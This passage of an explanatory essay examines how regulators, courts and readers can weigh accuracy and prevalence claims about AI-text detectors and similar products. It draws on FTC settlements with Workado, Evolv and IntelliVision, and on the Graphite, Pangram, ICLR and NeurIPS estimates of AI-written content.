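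The difference between 53 and 74.5 percent affects how far a flag could be trusted. The students' published scores imply that their test sets were half human and half AI text. If the two non-academic figures come from the same test, the model must have classified about 95.8 percent of the human texts correctly, since the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. It would then have wrongly flagged only about 4 percent of them. A coin toss would have flagged about half, so on human texts the model would have done much better than an FTC official's description of the product as "no better than a coin toss" suggests.

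On these numbers, a flag was about 13 times more common on AI texts than on human ones, so it was fairly good evidence of AI writing. A pass was much weaker evidence, because it only halved the odds that AI had written the text. Workado promoted the detector partly to marketers who wanted to know whether their AI-written copy would be noticed, and for them passing an AI text was the worse mistake.

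The only non-academic texts that Sivesind and Winje mention on the model's web page are introductions to Wikipedia articles, with AI versions written by GPT-3, an older model than ChatGPT. The 53.2 percent therefore probably comes from those. If so, both the kind of writing and the AI that produced it changed between the two tests, and nobody can tell which change lowered accuracy more. The FTC would also have had no measurement of how the detector performed on marketing copy, but it didn't need one because Workado was responsible for having that evidence.

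The same students used the same methods to train a second detector on Wikipedia introductions, and it was 99.8 percent accurate on similar text. Their approach worked well when the training texts matched the test texts. Workado's mistake was to sell a detector of ChatGPT-written abstracts as a detector for all kinds of text. Training on more kinds of text helped only partly. A third version, trained on both abstracts and Wikipedia, had an F1 score of 0.997 on Wikipedia but 0.829 on abstracts.

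The Workado case is poor evidence about detectors in general. Workado's detector was a small, free model trained on the output of only one chatbot, and the leading commercial products have done far better in outside tests.

### What Workado agreed to

Workado settled without admitting or denying the charges. It paid no penalty, but each future violation of the settlement could cost up to $53,088. The FTC's *Decision and Order* took effect in August 2025 and normally lasts 20 years. It covers any Workado product for detecting AI-made content, including images.

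The company may not make a claim about how well such a product works unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and it must still have it each time it repeats the claim. The evidence must be sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness", so an old test of a detector may not support a claim about text from newer AI models. Workado must also keep records of:

- the test data, where they came from, and how many items belonged to each class
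- the reasons for choosing its methods and measures
- the steps it took to keep training data out of the test
- why the test data suit the way customers are expected to use the product
- the statistical results, including tables of right and wrong verdicts for each class

A company with these records could answer most questions about its accuracy figure. Workado must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims, including customer complaints, and email its subscribers about the settlement.

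The public doesn't get to see the records. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a requirement that the company post a statement of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order doesn't include that requirement, though it still mentions a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence". The privacy group EPIC (2025) praised the FTC for acting and asked it to also require independent testing. The FTC declined, saying the order already offered enough protection. If Workado advertises a new figure, a journalist will know that evidence should exist but will have no right to inspect it.

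### Evolv and the "fully independent" test

The FTC's case against Evolv Technologies concerned both the company's own claims and an outside test. Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use AI to find weapons, and its customers include hundreds of American schools. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labor costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50 percent.

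Evolv had advertised a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi. The public version, from March 2022, gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reported that a private version gave it 1.3 out of 3 for large knives, which the scanner missed in 42 percent of 24 walkthroughs. With 10 misses in 24 tries, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 24 to 61 percent, and any rate in that range contradicts a claim to detect all weapons.

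The overall score hid this because it averaged weapons detection with much easier requirements, such as working LED lights. IPVM, a research firm that covers security equipment, reports in its investigation *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* that Evolv drafted the scoring criteria, paid for the test and edited the report through at least 14 drafts. Evolv had called NCS4 a "trusted, fully independent third party".

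NCS4 disputes part of this account. It told IPVM that Evolv used tracked changes only to give feedback, that NCS4 did not edit individual ratings, and that its reports are not "a validation of capabilities". Evolv said that publishing the scanner's weaknesses would help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold which knives it misses, but Evolv should still have mentioned the serious failures when it advertised the average.

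The FTC treated Evolv's description of the test as a separate deception. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarizes the charge that Evolv failed to disclose that it had a role in designing the test and removing negative findings, and that it sponsored NCS4 lunches. In December 2024, a federal court approved a settlement that bans unsupported claims about "testing, or the results of any testing", among other things. The settlement also gave some schools the right to cancel their contracts.

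The schools got no refunds. Ferguson explains that a 2021 Supreme Court decision prevents the FTC from getting refunds through the kind of lawsuit it brought.

Evolv admitted nothing and maintained, in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, that the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products and had objected only to past marketing. That is hard to reconcile with the first charge, that Evolv made false and unsupported claims about how well the scanner worked.

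### "Zero bias" and one error in 100,000

IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, claimed that its product had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and showed no gender or racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for either claim. In tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, IntelliVision's software was not among the 100 best, and its error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and variants it created from those images.

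The final order, from January 2025, requires IntelliVision to have competent and reliable testing before it makes claims about accuracy or bias. No test could prove that bias is exactly zero, because any sample could miss a small difference. A company can support a narrower claim, such as that the error rates for two groups differ by less than a stated amount.

States can also act under their own consumer protection laws. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised that its summaries had a "severe hallucination rate", or rate of seriously harmful inventions, of less than one in 100,000. Texas alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, and Pieces denied wrongdoing. By the rule of three, Pieces would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support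 that rate. If Pieces advertises such measures, the settlement requires it to explain what they mean and how it calculates them.

### The UK and the EU

British and European rules also put the burden of proof on the seller. The UK's advertising code requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them. The Advertising Standards Authority, an industry-funded regulator, can demand the evidence and tell a company to withdraw an advertisement, but it can't impose fines. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without first going to court.

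EU law requires each member state to let its courts or regulators demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. The main directive protects consumers, but an older one on misleading advertising gives similar powers when the buyer is a business. The older directive matters for detectors because many of their customers are universities, banks and publishers.

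In practice, the three systems differ more in who enforces them and how they penalize violations than in what evidence a seller must hold. The British code explicitly excludes press releases, where many headline figures first appear.

### Studies and interviews

The substantiation rules apply to advertising, but a company's study or its chief executive's comment to a reporter may count as research or opinion, which the US Constitution protects much more strongly than advertising. This gap matters more for public debate than any weakness in the rules, because journalists and legislators often quote studies and interviews instead of sales pages.

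A document can be subject to advertising law even if the company calls it a study. US courts consider whether it looks like an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the company had a commercial motive. In 1983 the Supreme Court treated a condom maker's informational pamphlets about sexually transmitted disease as commercial speech, even though they discussed a matter of public importance.

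The leading case on company-funded research is *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 2013. ONY and the drug company Chiesi made competing treatments for the lungs of premature babies. Chiesi paid for an analysis of hospital records, and a peer-reviewed article based on it reported that babies who received ONY's drug were 49.6 percent more likely to die than those who received Chiesi's. ONY sued for false advertising, arguing that the article left out data on how long the babies stayed in hospital, which might have shown that the two groups weren't comparable.

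The court dismissed the case. It held that conclusions from non-fraudulent data can't be false advertising if they concern a real scientific disagreement and the authors describe their data and methods accurately. Chiesi and Cornerstone, which marketed Chiesi's drug in the US, could also promote the article's findings as long as they didn't misrepresent them.

There is a good argument for this protection. Judges and juries are badly placed to decide which of two statistical methods is better, while other researchers can reanalyze the data or run a new study. Without the protection, a detector company could sue academics who found a high false positive rate, and a chatbot developer could sue an auditor over its choice of prompts. The threat of a lawsuit would discourage people from publishing unwelcome results, since even a researcher who won might not be able to afford the defense.

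But the court's reasoning depends on openness. Readers of the article about the babies could learn how its authors reached their conclusion and who paid them. A vendor that keeps its prompts, test set or threshold secret prevents the criticism that is supposed to replace a lawsuit. It also isn't clear how far *ONY* protects a report that a company publishes on its own website without peer review.

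Another appeals court distinguished research from sales material in 2014. PlastiPure, which marketed plastics free of estrogen-like chemicals, distributed a brochure claiming that a competitor's plastic could release them. Its sister company, a testing laboratory, had contributed to a peer-reviewed paper with similar findings. A jury found the brochure's claims false or misleading, and the court upheld a ban on using them to sell products. PlastiPure argued that it was taking part in a scientific debate, but the court said the company could still publish research under the ban.

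Comments to reporters can be even harder to challenge. In *Boule v. Hutton* (2003), the owners of a collection of paintings sued an art gallery over its statements in *ARTnews* magazine questioning whether the works were genuine. The court that later decided *ONY* held that the statements were not advertising, because the gallery was answering a journalist's questions on a subject of public interest. By the same reasoning, a detector company's chief executive might escape a false advertising claim over an accuracy figure given in an interview, even though the same words would invite a claim if they appeared on the company's home page.

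A court would probably treat the August 2025 audit that produced NewsGuard's 35 percent figure as journalism or research, but the page that uses the figure to promote NewsGuard's own chatbot looks much more like advertising. The audit is evidence for the figure, but a regulator could still ask whether the page misleads customers by not mentioning the malign prompts.

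## How can someone who cannot rerun a test weigh its result?

The law may require a company to hold evidence for its accuracy figure, but readers usually can't see that evidence. They can still learn a lot from what the company has published. The steps below start with those that take the least work.

1. Find the original document. Figures change as people repeat them, as when the projection of eight million deepfakes became a fact, and news stories often leave out error rates.
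2. Restate exactly what the testers counted, including the period and the rule for what qualified. Two figures that seem to conflict may measure different things.
3. Check that the tested population matches the claim. Workado's detector did well on research abstracts and badly on other text.
4. Look for a control group, meaning items whose origin is already known, such as text from before ChatGPT. Without one, nobody can separate real AI text from the detector's false positives.
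5. Recompute the uncertainty from the number of items and the error rates. If a claim is that something passed 50 percent, a few points of error can undo it.
6. Ask who gains. A motive alone can't show that a figure is wrong, so this step comes after the arithmetic.
7. Look for an independent test. This is usually the best evidence, but a reader needs the second step to tell whether the other test measured the same thing.
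8. Decide how strong a sentence or decision the figure can bear. A figure can be good enough for a warning and too weak for a punishment.

### Graphite's estimate of AI-written articles

In October 2025 Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies attract visitors from search engines, announced a study finding that AI was producing more new web articles than people. TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds* and Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) both described this study, though their headlines are nearly opposite.

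The original document is Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*. Graphite randomly sampled 43,000 web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Both news stories gave 65,000, so the page may have changed since. Each article was in English, had at least 100 words, was dated between January 2020 and May 2025, and carried code that identifies it to search engines as an article. Graphite ran the articles through a detector from the company Surfer and counted an article as AI-generated if the detector attributed more than half of its content to AI.

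The claim is therefore that in November 2024, Surfer's detector classified more than half of new English articles of this kind as mostly AI-written. It doesn't cover social media posts, shop pages or other languages. Sites that label their articles for search engines probably care more than most about search traffic, which gives them a reason to publish cheap articles in bulk. The claim is also about what sites publish rather than what people read, and Graphite suspects that AI articles get proportionally fewer readers.

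As a control, Graphite ran Surfer's detector on 15,894 articles dated before ChatGPT's launch, and it flagged 4.2 percent of them. The detector missed 0.6 percent of 6,009 articles that Graphite had generated, all with GPT-4o, so it may miss a larger share of articles generated by other models.

Graphite published the flagged share without correcting it for these errors. With the correction formula from earlier, a flagged share of 50 percent becomes a true share of 48.1 percent, and the true share passes half only if the detector flags more than 51.8 percent of articles. About 27,000 of the articles date from the 30 months after ChatGPT's launch. If they are evenly spread, that is roughly 900 a month, which gives each month's share a sampling margin of error of about 3.3 points. The data support "about half", but they are not precise enough to show that AI-written articles overtook human-written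 ones in a particular month.

Graphite has since replaced the study with *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which averaged the results of three detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks) on 55,400 articles. The AI share was 49.6 percent in early 2025, 50.9 percent at the end of that year and 49.9 percent in early 2026. With about 3,000 articles a quarter, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 1.8 points, so none of the three can be distinguished from half. Running three detectors on the same articles doesn't reduce that margin.

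The new estimates are on average 3.3 points lower than the old ones, which Graphite attributes to averaging several detectors. Surfer's false positives could explain much of the drop. The first study put the AI share at 39 percent a year after ChatGPT's launch. Correcting for Surfer's errors lowers that to 36.6 percent, close to the new study's 35.9 percent.

Pangram flagged 1.8 percent of the articles in the new control group, all dated before ChatGPT, although Pangram 4 flagged almost none of the old pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. The detector versions probably differed, but the dates may matter more. Graphite appears to have taken its articles from a March 2026 crawl and trusted their publication dates, and a site can rewrite an old article with AI without changing its date. That paper instead used copies that Common Crawl had saved before 2022. If some of Graphite's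 "human" articles contain AI text, its false positive rates are too high and the correction removes too much.

Graphite's commercial interest doesn't clearly favor one result. A striking number brings publicity, but the agency probably gains more from its related finding that AI articles do poorly in search results, since that is a reason to hire an agency. Graphite also deserves credit for publishing a second study that weakened its headline from "more" to "as many".

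### The October 2026 study of web pages

The best independent comparison is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, from October 2026. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, and used the pages from before 2022 to correct for false positives. They estimated that 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95 percent interval of 22.9 to 24.4 percent. The share was 33 percent for English-only pages and 17 percent for pages with no English. It was about 30 percent on .com sites and 6 percent on US government sites.

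This doesn't contradict Graphite, because the researchers counted all the pages in each snapshot, old and new. If 60 percent of pages predated modern text generators and AI wrote half of the rest, AI would account for 20 percent of all pages and 50 percent of new ones.

The trends also differ, but they may be compatible. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles stopped rising in early 2025, while the web researchers found that the AI share of all pages grew faster after January 2025, by 8.1 points a year instead of 4.6. If half of new articles are AI-written, the share of all pages will keep rising as new pages are added. It would also have risen more slowly in 2023 and 2024, when the AI share of new articles was still climbing. This may not explain all of the acceleration, and the web study included many kinds of page that Graphite left out.

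The web study's estimate depends mostly on one detector, an openly available Pangram model, because the other, Binoculars, was hardly better than chance on these pages by the researchers' own analysis. They also had to take the Pangram model's false negative rate from benchmarks, some of which contain text from 2023-era generators. If the model misses more of today's AI text than of the benchmark text, the true share is higher than 24 percent. The narrow interval depends on the benchmark rates carrying over reasonably well to current web pages.

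One study suggests that about half of new English-language articles are mostly AI-written, and the other suggests that roughly a quarter of the pages a crawler can reach contain some AI text. Neither supports the claim that AI now writes most of the internet.

### Pangram's estimate for ICLR reviews

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI research conference, publishes the reviews of submitted papers. On 18 November 2025, Emi (2025), who works at Pangram, reported in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that 15,899 reviews for the 2026 conference were fully AI-generated and that more than half of the reviews had some AI involvement. The post gives a total of 70,000 reviews, which would make the fully AI-generated share 23 percent, but ICLR later put the total at 76,139, which makes it 21 percent.

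Emi ran the detector on every review, so all the uncertainty comes from how it classified them and none from sampling. Pangram's EditLens model sorted the reviews into five categories, from fully human through three levels of AI editing to fully AI-generated. The distinction between the heaviest level of editing and full generation matters because ICLR let reviewers use AI for spelling and grammar, but having it write the whole review could break the conference's code of ethics.

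As a control, Emi ran EditLens on all the 2022 reviews, and it labeled none of them fully AI-generated. This shows that EditLens rarely mistakes purely human reviews for AI ones. But those reviewers didn't have ChatGPT to polish their writing, so the control doesn't show how often EditLens mislabels human reviews polished with AI.

Pangram had an obvious interest in the result, and the post ends with a call for conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. EditLens was in a private test phase, so most outsiders couldn't rerun the analysis. In Pangram's favor, it published its results for the papers and reviews, and it did the work after a researcher publicly offered a bounty for such an analysis.

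Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, supplied the missing control. They took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier and used AI models to produce versions with different amounts of AI help. Pangram labeled none of the human reviews as AI and caught 98.3 percent of the fully AI-generated ones. It also labeled as AI:

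- 3.1 percent of the reviews that an AI had polished under strict instructions to keep the content
- about 20 percent of those polished under looser instructions, which often led the AI to add points of its own
- more than 90 percent of the reviews that an AI had expanded from a person's key points

Whether the last group counts as a mistake depends on what one wants to know. The AI versions were about four times as long as the key points, so AI wrote most of the words, but a person supplied the main judgments. A conference that wants to know whether reviewers read the paper would care more about the judgments.

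The true share could be slightly or well below 21 percent, depending on how often Pangram mislabeled polished reviews. Suppose that 40 percent of ICLR's reviewers wrote their own reviews and then polished them with AI. If Pangram mislabeled 3.1 percent of these reviews, about 940 of its 15,899 flags would be wrong, and the true share would be about 20 percent. If it mislabeled 20 percent, about 6,100 flags would be wrong, and the true share would be about 13 percent. The 40 percent is invented, and nobody knows how carefully real reviewers wrote their prompts.

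*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) provides a second check using a different kind of detector, which compares the points a review makes with those AI models make about the same paper. On reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, EditLens labeled 24 percent as AI-generated, while Sem-Detect labeled 5 percent. Sem-Detect placed 61 percent in a middle category for human reviews refined by AI, compared with 32 percent for EditLens.

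That middle category is probably too big, since Sem-Detect put 35 percent of older, purely human reviews in it. Sem-Detect also caught only about 65 percent of AI reviews when the models and prompts were unfamiliar. Even if it missed about 35 percent of AI reviews at ICLR and none of its flags were wrong, the true share of AI reviews there would be about 8 percent. Duarte and colleagues could not establish which detector was right.

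Other evidence favors Pangram. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that a search of 159,775 author comments found 58 ICLR reviews that authors had said were AI-written. Pangram had labeled 50 of those reviews fully AI-generated, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Some authors may have looked up Pangram's public results before complaining, which would make the agreement weaker evidence. The comparison also covers only a tiny fraction of the flagged reviews.

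These checks support the statement that Pangram's detector classified 21 percent of the reviews as fully AI-generated. People probably wrote or planned some of those reviews themselves, so the checks don't justify calling all 15,899 reviewers cheats.

### How the cost of errors sets the standard

The final step depends on what happens if the figure is wrong. Decision theorists express this as a threshold. Acting on a flag is worthwhile if the probability that it is right exceeds

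harm of acting wrongly / (harm of acting wrongly + harm of wrongly doing nothing)

If a false accusation is 19 times as bad as letting a sham review pass, the threshold is 19/20, or 95 percent. If a flag only leads someone to reread the review, and a wasted reading does a quarter of the harm of a missed sham review, the threshold is 20 percent. In the two scenarios above, about 94 and 62 percent of Pangram's flags would be right. Both figures are well above the threshold for a second reading but below the one for an accusation.

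ICLR's organizers took roughly this approach. They ran two detectors and told area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews, which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs treated the flag as one aspect of a review's quality, much as they would unusual brevity. Requiring both detectors to agree reduces false flags, but the reduction is smaller if both tend to flag the same polished style.

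Another conference, NeurIPS (2026), used Pangram for a more serious decision. Its position paper track allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The organizers rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4 percent, mainly because of Pangram's scores. For another 123, they asked the authors to prove that they had followed the rule.

The organizers first made the test stricter. Pangram scores a paper by the share of its text segments that it flags, and 28.2 percent of submissions scored 100 percent when the segments were 250 to 350 words long. A short AI passage can get a long segment flagged, so the organizers switched to segments of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring 100 percent fell to 2.16 percent. None of 159 control papers from 2022 had even half of its segments flagged, but with a sample that size, the false positive rate at that threshold could still be as high as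 about 1.9 percent.

There was much less evidence about permitted AI use. The organizers had an AI copy-edit passages from only ten papers, and Pangram flagged none of them. That result is compatible with a true error rate as high as 26 percent per passage. Each rejected paper had at least half of its segments flagged, which is unlikely by accident if errors on different segments are independent. But Saha and colleagues point out that an author's style could cause errors throughout a paper.

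The rules for appeals are also questionable. Authors whose papers scored between 80 and 90 percent could usually submit evidence such as drafts. The organizers rejected 22 papers with scores as low as 50 percent, normally without appeal, because the authors had denied using AI or had not declared it. If the detector is right, those authors also broke the disclosure rules, but if it is wrong, an author who truthfully reported using no AI gets less chance to object than one who admitted using some. Because a rejection harms an author far more than a second reading burdens an area chair, all 178 should have had the same chance to show their drafts.

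### What a journalist, a legislator and a judge can do

A reporter can ask for the prompts or test items, the raw results and the product version, and can report a refusal. Graphite publishes its verdict on every article but withholds the web addresses to avoid identifying companies. A reporter can recalculate the percentages but can't read the flagged articles, and could ask to see 50 of them in confidence. When two tests disagree, giving a range is more honest than giving a single number. For example, a reporter could write that two detectors put the share of AI-generated ICLR reviews at 5 and 24 percent in the same sample. On a tight deadline, finding the original source and restating what the testers counted will catch many of the worst errors.

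Legislators have more time and can commission a test of the population their law would cover. A parliament in a country with few English web pages shouldn't rely on Graphite's figure, since the web researchers found AI text on English-only pages about twice as often as on pages with no English. If legislators have to pass a law before the results arrive, they can include a date for reviewing the evidence. The share of web pages with AI text has been rising by about eight percentage points a year, so any figure in the law's preamble will soon be out of date.

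A judge can order a company to disclose the evidence behind its figure, under a protective order if necessary, or exclude the figure under the admissibility rules described earlier. Suppose a reviewer admits to polishing a review with AI but sues over an accusation that AI wrote all of it. Pangram's reported false positive rate of one in 10,000 would be the wrong figure to give a jury, because it applies to fully human text. The judge could instead demand results for human-written reviews polished with AI. US federal judges can also appoint their own expert, which helps when only one side can afford one.

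### What reporting standards ask for

Several bodies have recently described what people who test AI should publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives a minimum list:

- the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to
- the method
- the exact model or system and its settings
- the limitations, including statistical uncertainty
- potential conflicts of interest

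It recommends confidence intervals for almost all results. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74 to 89 percent, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the UK and the EU, gives more detail on tests with automated graders in its *Best Practice* (2026). It says testers should define what they want to measure before they start, compare the grader's verdicts with human judgments on a representative sample, and record every change to prompts or scoring. The document doesn't cover the interpretation of results or red teaming, so it wouldn't apply to tests like Cisco's jailbreaking of DeepSeek.

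Researchers have proposed templates as well. *EvalCards* (2025) starts from a review of common shortcomings in published evaluations, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers tests of chemical and biological risks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks testers whether they ran evaluations they didn't report, whether the tested version matches the released one, and who received the results first. The answer to the last question would show whether one news outlet had an exclusive.

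*Evaluation Cards* also suggests ways to support a test's validity when the materials have to stay private. One is to publish a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. A vendor could publish the hash of its prompt list before a test and later show the list to an outside checker. Changing a single word would produce a different hash, so the checker could confirm that the vendor hadn't altered the list after seeing the results. The checker would still need to read the prompts to judge whether they were fair.

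These documents are guidance, mainly for tests of AI models. A company that publishes a detector's accuracy or a prevalence estimate has no duty to follow them, but most of the Canadian list applies equally well to those figures. Graphite's second study satisfies much of the list, with a clear method, error rates for each detector and a section on limitations, but it gives no margin of error for the 50 percent figure. Emi's post explains the method and the control group but includes no test of polished human reviews, which is the most important limitation for the 21 percent figure.

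### Would strict demands silence the people who measure?

Vendors can object that such demands would leave the public with no figures. Pangram published its ICLR estimate while review was under way, but the tests by Saha and Duarte's teams appeared in March and May 2026, after organizers and authors had needed the information. The web study came a year after Graphite's first one. If only studies of that quality could appear, people would still have opinions about AI text, but based on worse evidence. According to Axios, a 2022 Europol report estimated that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026. Graphite's estimate of about half of new articles was rough, but far more informative than that forecast.

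The objection is right about burdensome demands. Requiring an independent replication before anyone may publish a number would mostly protect large companies and slow universities. But the most useful items on the Canadian list take almost no effort to report, because a company that has just run a test already knows its sample size, product version, threshold and counting rule. A margin of error takes a few minutes to calculate. Running EditLens on a few hundred AI-polished reviews would have taken Pangram longer, but it would have been little extra work for a company that analyzed more than 70,000.

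Whoever wants to act on the figure should be responsible for the evidence that is expensive to gather. Pangram could reasonably publish its estimate with one good control group, but a conference that wants to punish reviewers should first test the detector on the kinds of AI use the conference permits. The Canadian institute similarly recommends disclosure in proportion to the possible impact and risk of the system being tested. According to a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, France's AI institute advises testers who are short of money to start with the decision their results should inform.

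Some vendors may still stay silent because they fear rivals will copy their test sets or chatbot developers will train on their prompts. They could show the material to an outside laboratory in confidence, but somebody has to pay for that. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pool money for outside assessments, starting with the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The plan wouldn't cover detector companies unless they set up a similar fund.
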